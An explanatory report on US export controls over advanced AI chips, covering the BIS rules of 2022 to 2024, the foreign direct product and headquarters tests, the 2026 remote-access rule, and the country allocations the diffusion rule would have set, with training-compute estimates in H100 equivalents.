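# US chip export controls, the AI diffusion rule and frontier AI training abroad

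## How can US law control a chip after it has left the country?

US export controls on advanced chips limit which companies and countries can obtain the processors used to train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of these rules in October 2022, targeting China, and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 it issued the much broader Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule, which would have required a licence for chips going almost anywhere and rationed the supply to most countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rescinding rule also introduced a licence requirement for chips in data centres outside China when Chinese companies rent their computing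 power.

Frontier training, meaning the training of a model with about as much computation as the largest models of its time, happens on big clusters of these chips. A government that controls the chips therefore has some influence over who trains such models and where, even if it has no law about training. How much influence it has depends on laws that are older than modern AI and odd in places. For example, the United States claims authority over a chip that a Taiwanese company made, that a Malaysian company owns and that may never have been in the United States.

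### Why developers need so many chips, and who makes them

Training a model means adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, a little at a time, until its outputs improve. Each adjustment takes a huge number of multiplications and additions, and graphics processing units (GPUs) suit the work because they do thousands of these at once. A single H100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, would take about nine thousand years to carry out 10^26 operations, the amount of computation above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies. Twenty thousand H100s would take about five and a half months.

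Those twenty thousand chips would also have to work as one machine. A large model does not fit in a single chip's memory, so engineers split it across many chips, which constantly exchange partial results over very fast links. For this reason, developers usually put the chips in one building or a few neighbouring ones. Such a site is expensive, draws as much power as a town and is hard to hide.

Supply is also concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the GPUs that developers outside China use for training. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips, along with those of its American rival AMD. TSMC's factories rely on American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of material, and chip designers everywhere rely on American design software. The United States therefore has leverage over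 Nvidia because it is an American company, and separate leverage over TSMC because it depends on American tools.

### Which chips the rules cover

The legal basis is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. BIS lists sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a code. The first digit stands for the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter for the type of item (A for physical goods, D for software, E for technology). Entry 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some of these products were already listed under other entries for other reasons, such as encryption, so BIS (2023) added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries to identify them.

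Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. National Law Review (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the operation. The "twice" is there because each step is one multiplication and one addition. In simpler terms, TPP is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

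989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, which gives the same score because the numbers are half as long. If a chip's scores at different lengths differ, the highest one counts.

For a group of chips BIS adds up the scores and calls the total aggregate TPP. Converting that total into a speed of training takes two steps: divide by 16 to recover peak 16-bit operations per second, in trillions, then multiply by utilisation, the fraction of the peak that the chips reach in practice. Utilisation is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. A working assumption of 35 per cent is reasonable for a large run. For 20,000 H100s the sum goes like this:

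- aggregate TPP: 20,000 × 15,832 = 316.6 million
- peak speed: 316.6 million ÷ 16 = 19.8 million trillion operations a second, or 1.98 × 10^19
- training speed at 35 per cent: 6.9 × 10^18 operations a second, or about 6 × 10^23 a day
- time to reach 10^26 operations: about 167 days

The estimate scales with this assumption, so at 50 per cent the run would take 117 days. Dividing by 16 also overstates the training performance of some newer chips. National Law Review gives Nvidia's B300 a score of roughly 54,000, which appears to be based on 4-bit numbers, and developers use those more for running models than for training them. The division is exact for H100s, which makes "H100 equivalents" a convenient unit.

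### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law

The EAR still apply to goods after they leave the country. According to BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the regulations' scope, they cover everything inside the United States, all goods of US origin "wherever located", and foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American content. That share is usually 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent if the destination is one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. For some sensitive goods, any amount of controlled American content is enough.

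A GPU that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a customer elsewhere in Asia might meet none of those tests. The foreign direct product rule covers such cases by bringing goods made abroad under US control because US technology or equipment was used to make them. The rule has several versions for different purposes, and the one for advanced computing dates from October 2022. As worded in November 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* made that version depend on how the product was made and where it is going.

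A chip covered by 3A090, 4A090 or the ".z" paragraphs meets the production test if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any essential piece of equipment is the product of such technology. Testing equipment counts as essential, so a single American-derived machine on the production line can be enough. The destination test requires the seller to have "knowledge" that the chip is bound for certain groups of countries, or for a company anywhere that is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.

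Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company orders a rack of H100s, and the seller ships it from Taiwan. The rack meets the rule's production condition because the H100 is a 3A090 chip and TSMC makes it with American equipment. It meets the destination condition because the buyer's parent company is in China, a D:5 country. The sale therefore needs a US licence, even though no part of it takes place in the United States. The November 2024 version of the rule would not have covered the sale if a French company in Lyon had ordered the same rack for itself and no party to the deal was based in a D:5 country or had a parent company there.

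Most goods subject to the EAR are shipped without a licence. BIS treats its authority over an item as a separate question from whether the regulations require a licence to send that item to a particular place and customer.

US control over TSMC's output under the foreign direct product rule depends on TSMC's need for American tools. The rule would not cover a factory that used none of those tools and made chips from designs and software with no American input. No such factory currently makes leading AI chips in quantity, though China has strong reasons to want one.

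### The headquarters test

The Singapore example depended on the headquarters test, which applies a rule to a company according to where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the chips are. BIS added this test to the chip controls in October 2023. A rule based only on destination covers a shipment to Shanghai but not one to a Shanghai company's data centre in Johor, which the headquarters test does cover. The older destination rule still matters because it covers the reverse case, such as a European firm installing restricted chips in its Shanghai office.

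The test uses country group D:5, which consists of China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. Under the 2024 wording, the rule applies when a covered company is a party to the transaction in any role, whether as purchaser, intermediary, consignee or end user.

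Companies can, however, change their headquarters on paper. A Chinese parent might spin off its overseas arm, or investors might set up a new firm in a neutral country with the same engineers. BIS anticipated this in its November 2026 rule, which expects data centres to check whether their customers have direct or indirect owners from China or another D:5 country. Ownership is harder to trace than an address, and the quality of these checks will vary a good deal between data centres.

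### Shipment, resale and change of use

Three kinds of event can trigger a licence requirement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Singapore sends American servers to Vietnam. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, even if the hardware does not move. A Malaysian company's sale of its servers to the tenant next door is a transfer, and keeping them but using them for a materially different purpose can also be one.

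US law can reach a chip abroad by regulating how it is used. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a foreign data centre may receive its chips lawfully but need a licence later if it begins to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Chips already installed abroad can therefore need a new authorisation when their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can also exert control through software, because some hardware needs a licence key from its maker before it will run, and the EAR treat the key like the hardware it unlocks. If BIS imposes a licence requirement after the original sale, the requirement also applies to a renewal key sent abroad.

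Rented chips have always been hard to fit under export controls. When a company in Hangzhou rents time on GPUs in Malaysia, no chip changes hands. The EAR treat some intangible events as exports, such as letting a foreign national see controlled technology or source code, even inside the United States. But sending a job to someone else's chip and getting the result back reveals no controlled technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to its customer, so the service was outside the EAR. The law restricted possessing chips but barely covered using them. The 2026 rule attaches the restriction to the chips that make the service possible. WilmerHale's lawyers think the rule may exceed BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

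These controls do not apply to chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. According to National Law Review, the text of the 2026 rule does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from an American facility.

When a licence is necessary, the outcome depends on the policy that BIS applies to the application. BIS normally grants the licence under a presumption of approval and refuses it under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application without a presumption either way. BIS can also write a licence exception, which lets transactions that meet stated conditions go ahead without an application. It can change these policies and exceptions without changing the control list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips for China and Macau from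 a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, though the chips still needed a licence. Licence conditions can also bind the buyer after delivery. The revision, for example, requires the recipient to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### What a seller has to know

Much of this control depends on what the seller knew. A distributor that sells to an honest-looking firm in Thailand cannot be certain where the servers will be in a year, so a rule that required certainty would catch almost nobody. BIS therefore defines "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. A compliance blog at NYU describes this standard as an equal alternative to actual knowledge. BIS infers awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them, so a seller gains no legal protection by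 deliberately not asking who is behind an order.

The November 2026 rule sets a higher standard for suppliers to data centres. A supplier should obtain evidence of the data centre's checks on its own customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

Violations are harder to prove abroad. BIS may investigate overseas, check a buyer before granting a licence and inspect goods after they arrive, but the regulations commit its officials to act with due care in another country's jurisdiction and, as far as possible, within that country's laws. In practice, an inspector in Kuala Lumpur needs local cooperation. The stronger sanction is to restrict future shipments. The 2026 rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies at scale 90 days to obtain a licence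 "or face future export restrictions", and BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it American goods and often cannot get one. An operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's newest chips every other year has much more to lose from this than one that is content to keep running the chips it already has.

### Rules about chips and rules about training

These controls apply to items, which the EAR define as commodities, software or technology, and not to activities such as training a model. The diffusion rule would have added one product of training, the weights of certain advanced models, to the control list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule removed that entry.

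A rule about chips determines who may hold or use a given amount of hardware, and in which country. It does not cover how a developer trains a model, what the model can do, or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities before release. Rules about training regulate the developer's conduct, as California's law does by requiring large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. That duty would be much the same whichever company made the chips. The November 2026 rule does regulate conduct to a small extent. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat, so a licence can depend on what the rented chips are for. Even with this exemption, BIS considers how the hardware is used and does not assess whether a model is safe.

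"Offshore training" means training outside the country whose government wants to regulate the developer. It covers two situations, and the choice between these kinds of rule looks different in each. In one, the United States wants to hold back a foreign developer that trains in a third country because it cannot get enough chips at home. The standard example is a Chinese laboratory that rents GPUs in Malaysia. The headquarters test and the limits on rented computing power exist to deal with this situation.

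The other case begins in the United States. If Congress or a state put costly duties on frontier training, an American laboratory might respond by building its next cluster in the Gulf or Scandinavia, or by moving the whole company. The government would then be worried about a developer that it regards as its own and has spent years helping to obtain chips. The headquarters test does not restrict such a company while its parent stays in the United States, or after a move, unless the new home is Macau or a country under an arms embargo. In some countries the current rules favour it. Since November 2026 most buyers have needed a licence to bring advanced chips into Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, while companies with American headquarters need none, provided that BIS receives the required reports.

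## How did the rules of 2022 to 2024 limit where large clusters could be built?

The October 2022 rule restricted chip sales only to China. A data centre in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or Vietnam could still buy as many advanced chips as it could pay for, and so could most Chinese companies if they installed the chips abroad. By the end of 2024, BIS required licences for shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned buyers anywhere. BIS made most of these changes in response to something Nvidia or its customers had done under an earlier version of the rule.

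### The thresholds of October 2022

BIS started with letters to individual companies. Nvidia and AMD received notices in late August 2022 that limited their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The EAR allow BIS to tell a single company that certain shipments need a licence, so it can act before a general rule is ready.

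The general rule followed on 7 October, and its chip controls took effect two weeks later. Some companies complained about the short notice. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting traffic in both directions. BIS later revised the computing measure and renamed it TPP. Nvidia's A100, the usual training chip at the time, scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so BIS seems to have chosen both thresholds to cover it.

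The threshold for links suited a rule about clusters, because slow links make the chips in a training run wait longer for data from one another. A fast chip with slow links is still useful for running a finished model or for work that fits on a few chips, so BIS could hope to hold back training in China while leaving Nvidia some business there.

Applications to send these chips to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS also tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek and seven national supercomputing centres. Foreign factories that relied on American technology now needed licences for a much wider range of the goods they supplied to these organisations. Most other Chinese companies could still buy A100s for use outside China.

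### A limit on the cluster itself

The same rule also restricted whole clusters. Suppliers needed a licence to provide listed chips, computers and components if they knew these would go into a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The space is equivalent to 400 racks, each six and a half feet high, filling 6,400 square feet of floor.

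An H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives the size of cluster that meets the definition:

- chips needed: 200,000 trillion ÷ 67 trillion = about 2,985
- servers, at eight chips each: about 373
- racks, at four servers each: 94, or less than a quarter of the 400 that fit in the space

The limit was low for frontier training. On the assumptions used earlier, 2,985 H100s would need about three years to reach 10^26 operations. Spreading the machines out would not have helped much, because staying under the limit would have required more than 111 cubic feet per server, slightly more than a rack occupies. The measured volume includes empty floor between racks and can extend to the storeys above and below. BIS confirmed in 2023 that computers connected over the internet across long distances did not count as one supercomputer.

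The definition reflects its origins in weapons research. Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic to simulate explosions and airflow, whereas developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers. BIS's stated concerns in 2022 included nuclear weapons design. It believed that two machines at China's national supercomputing centres, built by the National University of Defense Technology, were used in nuclear explosive activities. Its 2023 rule focused much more on frontier AI models, which BIS feared could help with weapons design, military planning and cyber attacks.

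The supercomputer control was stricter than the chip control in that it covered many items well below the chip thresholds and allowed no licence exceptions, even for spare parts. An operator in China that had lawfully built its cluster before October 2022 could not get American replacement parts without a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumably refuse. When a company asked BIS to relax this, BIS answered that it no longer supported the use of such equipment in China. BIS expected the supercomputer and chip-factory controls in this part of the rule to produce only five extra licence applications a year.

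Suppliers, however, could not always tell whether they were supplying a "supercomputer". One company pointed out that a Chinese installation might be below the threshold when a supplier checked it and cross it later with parts from someone else. BIS replied that suppliers should weigh the information they received in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect them to collect a signed statement from every computer user in China. The control also applied only to supercomputers in China, so in 2022 a Chinese company could build a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, at ten times the threshold size without coming under it.

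### The A800 and the H800

Chips needed a licence for sale to China only if they met both of two thresholds, one for computing power and one for link speed, so Nvidia kept selling there by slowing the links. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's links slowed from 900 to 400. Both chips kept the full 16-bit speed of the originals. The H800 scored 15,832 for computing power, more than three times the limit, but Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

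Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can recover much of the loss by changing how they divide the model between chips and by sending less data at each step. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already lost confidence in the link threshold by October 2023, when it wrote that certain chips outside the original controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The A800 and H800 were the obvious examples.

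The October 2023 thresholds no longer include the speed of the links. (BIS states in one reply to public comments that the old criterion remains, but the revised thresholds do not contain it.) A data centre chip now falls into the most restricted class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An A100, with an area of 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6.04.

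BIS added a density limit to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Three chips, each with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 280 square millimetres, would have a combined TPP of 5,100, more than an A100's. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a Chinese company could buy thousands of them without a licence, but each has a density of 6.07 and so needs one.

Exporters could send weaker data-centre chips, in a second class called 3A090.b, to China under a new licence exception. They had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object. Powerful gaming cards that Nvidia did not design or market for data centres were eligible for the same exception.

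The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed in late October that the government had moved the date up to that week for the company's data-centre chips. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 for almost a year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both figures are just under the lower class's thresholds, so the chip needed no licence for China at the end of 2024.

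### Forty more countries and every Chinese-owned buyer

By 2023 BIS was also citing public reports that Chinese companies were getting around the rules by buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It responded by requiring licences for exports to many more countries, and to Chinese-owned companies in every country.

BIS selected the countries from three existing groups in the EAR: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). It left out any country that was also in A:5 or A:6, the groups of close partners, so Israel was exempt. The licence requirement applied to about 40 countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Egypt, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam.

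These groups only loosely matched BIS's aim of blocking diversion through countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. Malaysia and Singapore have many such ties, but neither was in the groups because neither is a missile or embargo concern. Indonesia and Thailand were also outside the licence zone. A Malaysian company could order 50,000 H100s in 2024 without a BIS licence, whereas a Vietnamese company needed one for a single server.

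The headquarters test partly made up for this. From November 2023, a Chinese-owned company needed a licence for these chips in Malaysia as well as in Vietnam. BIS reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, and applications for other buyers in the licence zone outside D:5 under a presumption of approval. BIS also extended the supercomputer control from China and Macau to all D:5 countries.

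In practice, a Chinese company could no longer lawfully own a large cluster of leading chips anywhere without a licence it was unlikely to get, but it could still try to rent access to one owned by a Malaysian company.

### Licences for the Gulf

The presumption of approval mattered most in the Gulf, where governments had the money and energy for very large clusters and had begun to plan them. In August 2023, two months before the October rule, Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required licences for A100s and H100s bound for certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. The Commerce Department denied that it had blocked sales to the region.

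The October rule turned this into a general requirement. Officials then handled licences more slowly than the rule's wording suggested. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that they had held up licences for large shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. They mainly worried that Chinese companies would get access to the chips once the shipments arrived.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is an example of how a buyer might satisfy the rules. Members of Congress had raised concerns about its links to Chinese companies, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under security commitments that the American and Emirati governments had helped negotiate. Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had approved the export of chips to a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates. The licence required Microsoft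 to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List.

Microsoft later said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under the licences of that period. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s. Even working as a single cluster, they would have taken about sixteen months to reach 10^26 operations. This capacity was useful but far smaller than that of the largest clusters in the United States, even though Microsoft was an American company with a friendly host government. BIS does not normally publish its licensing decisions, so it is hard to say how many other projects it delayed or how many buyers never applied.

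### Approved data centres

In October 2024 BIS offered data centre operators in the licence zone a way to avoid applying for a licence for each shipment. Its validated end user programme already let it approve certain factories in China and India in advance to receive controlled goods. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened a version of the programme to data centres in any country where advanced chips required a licence, except the D:5 countries.

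An operator had to disclose a great deal to qualify:

- its current and potential customers, and any dealings with companies on US sanctions and export control lists
- its physical security, its cybersecurity and the rules on which staff could reach the machines
- its plan for keeping prohibited suppliers' equipment out of the building
- how much computing power its customers needed for different purposes

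The operator's national government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments with assurances that the technology would be used safely. A committee of officials from several departments then considered the application and the host country's own export controls.

An approved operator had to report every six months what chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were, and it had to admit American inspectors. It could not pass the chips to another company in the same country, and BIS could withdraw its approval at any time.

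The Federal Register notice also lists conditions that BIS might attach, and one went beyond anything in the chip rules themselves. BIS could require an operator to promise not to provide computing power above a set threshold to "entities or countries of concern". This would let BIS limit what a foreign data centre rented out, as well as what it bought.

Only operators that wanted easier access to chips had a reason to accept these terms. A data centre in Malaysia could get the same chips without a licence or inspectors. The programme therefore put the heaviest obligations on operators in countries already under restriction, and BIS expected only about ten applications.

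### Memory for Chinese-made chips

All of these rules were based on the assumption that a large cluster would use chips from companies such as Nvidia. But Huawei and other Chinese companies were designing their own AI processors, so a cluster inside China might one day need no American chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which these processors also need.

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor would sit idle for much of a training run, because it can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can supply them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States made nearly all of the world's supply. BIS created a new entry for it, 3A090.c, which covers memory that moves more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. That threshold was low enough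 to include every type then in production.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the controls were necessary because this memory supplies the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need. BIS published them with new limits on chip-making equipment and additions to the Entity List, aiming to stop China from building a semiconductor industry that did not depend on foreign suppliers.

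Companies had to comply with the memory controls from 31 December 2024. They did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, because the packaged product follows the rules for the processor. Nvidia could therefore keep shipping H20s containing high-bandwidth memory to China, while Huawei's suppliers could not buy the same memory by itself. This made some sense if the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on weaker American chips, but it did less to limit the total computing power in China.

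### What was open at the end of 2024

For the leading data-centre chips, the outcome depended on where the chips were going and who owned the buyer.

| Destination | Buyer with no parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country | Buyer based in one of those places, or with its ultimate parent there |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the world, including Europe, Japan, India, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil | No licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
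| Licence zone outside D:5, including the Gulf states, Kazakhstan and Vietnam (but not Macau) | Licence needed, presumption of approval | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| China, Macau and the other D:5 countries | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The table is about receiving chips, and the rules did not clearly cover renting them. After the 2022 rule, a company told BIS that Chinese customers could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied in its 2023 rule that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. It asked cloud companies for their views, including on whether they should have to verify their customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed such checks for American cloud companies in January 2024 but had not made them final by the end of the year.

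In 2026, BIS argued that the headquarters rule of 2023 already covered some of these rentals, but a Malaysian data centre operator reading the rules in December 2024 would have had little reason to think so. BIS could make limits on Chinese customers a condition of licences for the Gulf, but it couldn't do this in Malaysia, where buyers needed no licence.

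## What would the diffusion rule have allowed in each country?

At the end of 2024 a Malaysian company could buy any number of H100s without a licence, because the rules depended on where a buyer was and who owned it. Under the diffusion rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, licensing would also have depended on how much computing power the buyer and its country already had. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but offered several ways to avoid applying for one or to be fairly sure of getting it.

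Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The limits below therefore never constrained buyers, but they are the closest the United States has come to deciding, country by country, how large a cluster anyone could build.

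### One licence requirement and three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the new requirement to class 3A090.a, which includes the H100, and to computers containing these chips. The weaker data-centre chips in class 3A090.b still needed licences only in the zone of about 40 countries, as before.

BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to match, changing its destination test to cover any location worldwide. Even a rack of H100s ordered by a French company in Lyon would then have come under American law and needed a licence, unless the company used an exception and accepted its conditions. BIS could therefore attach terms to a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a French customer.

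How easily a buyer could get chips depended first on which of three groups its country was in. The most favoured group was the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose countries whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

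The list included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving out Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece, among others. It also left out Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India.

The rule was strictest for Country Group D:5 countries and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for them and for companies with a parent company there.

Every other country fell into a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. The rule gives no number because it defines the group only as countries outside the other two. Most of the rule's provisions concerned these countries, most of which had not needed a licence before.

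### Buyers in allied countries

A company could receive unlimited chips in an allied country without a licence if its ultimate parent was based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. The buyer had to sign a certificate once, and the seller had to mention this licence exception with each shipment. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

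In the certificate, the buyer agreed not to pass the chips to a company based outside the allied group. It also agreed not to rent them to such a company for training a closed model (one whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training) with 10^26 operations or more. A Swiss developer would have needed BIS's agreement to rent 20,000 H100s in Germany for a five-month run of that size.

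The exception depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. An Emirati company with a data centre near Paris did not qualify, so it would have needed a licence. One provision of the rule gave a presumption of approval to anything going to France, but another put companies from middle-group countries under the capped system described below. An American company building in Malaysia without prior approval faced the reverse conflict, because its headquarters were in a favoured country but its data centre was not. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that the American company would have had the presumption of approval, but the regulation itself does not settle the point.

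### Small orders

A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. That is about 1,700 H100s, or 212 eight-chip servers. The limit covered deliveries from all sellers to an ultimate parent company and its subsidiaries combined.

Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, because the exception did not cover sales through distributors. They also had to collect a signed statement that the buyer was within its limit, send a copy to BIS within 30 days and give advance notice of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

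A cluster of 1,700 H100s is large enough for a university, a bank or a hospital network. Under the assumptions used earlier in this report, it would take more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. A company that ordered its maximum in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had about 5,100 chips, and would still have needed about 22 months to reach that total with all of them.

The rule did not limit how many companies in a country could use the exception. Thirty unconnected buyers could together have imported over 50,000 H100s a year. Combining those chips under one owner would have broken the rules, and BIS was relying on the signed statements and its ability to recognise front companies to prevent this.

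The small-order exception loosened the rules for Vietnam and the Gulf states. Since late 2023, a Vietnamese company had needed a licence for even a single server. According to BIS's explanation and the text of the exception, it could now order 212 without a licence. However, a separate section of the EAR lists the only exceptions that sellers may use for this zone, and BIS did not add the small-order exception to it. This was probably an oversight, since the section includes another exception created by the same rule.

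The other exception, for manufacturing, let private companies receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train models. Neither the company nor its parent could be in Macau or a D:5 country. Server makers could therefore keep assembling machines in Mexico or Malaysia for customers elsewhere, and those chips did not count towards the host country's limit.

### The country allocation

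Buyers without special status with BIS would have needed a licence for anything larger than a small order. BIS would have reviewed applications under a presumption of approval until the buyer's country reached its allocation for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s. After that, it would have refused them. The order for 50,000 H100s that a Malaysian company could have placed freely in 2024 would have exceeded the whole country's three-year allocation by about 100 chips.

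Every middle-group country had the same allocation, so India could license no more chips than Iceland. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the total. Chips that an owner had since lost, broken, moved or sold did not count either, so a country could replace old chips without using up more of its allocation.

Buyers would have decided how a country used its allocation. The rule did not let the host government choose between a national laboratory and a foreign cloud company, and BIS would have counted licences against the allocation as it granted them. To discourage speculative applications, BIS required a purchase order with each one and limited most of these licences to one year instead of the usual four.

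A government could have raised its allocation by up to 100 per cent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. The list of countries that had given these assurances was empty when BIS published the rule.

How much frontier training could a country do with 790 million TPP? Assume that one developer obtains the whole allocation as H100s, puts them in a single cluster and reaches 35 per cent utilisation:

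- peak speed: 790 million ÷ 16 = 49.4 million trillion operations a second, or 4.94 × 10^19
- training speed at 35 per cent: 1.73 × 10^19 operations a second, or 1.49 × 10^24 a day
- time to reach 10^26 operations: 67 days
- time to reach 5 × 10^26 operations: 335 days, or about 11 months

The allocation would therefore have limited frontier training in a middle-group country but not prevented it. A run of 10^26 operations would have been practical. A run five times as large, closer to the scale of the biggest runs of 2025, would have been possible if a developer used the cluster for almost nothing else for a year. With a doubled allocation, the larger run would have taken about five and a half months.

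These figures are the best case for a developer. If one developer had received the whole allocation, no other company in the country could have licensed a large order until 2028. The limit would also have tightened each year, because the allocation was fixed while frontier runs kept growing. BIS noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their training several-fold each year. If a frontier run needed 5 × 10^27 operations by 2027, the same cluster would have taken more than nine years to complete it.

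### National validated end users

A data centre operator could avoid the country allocation by becoming a validated end user. BIS split the validated end user programme for data centres, which it had opened in October 2024, into a national and a universal version.

National status was open to companies from anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau, and each approval covered one country. The operator's chips did not count towards the country allocation. Instead, each company had its own cap in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027:

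| Period | Cap per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
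| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

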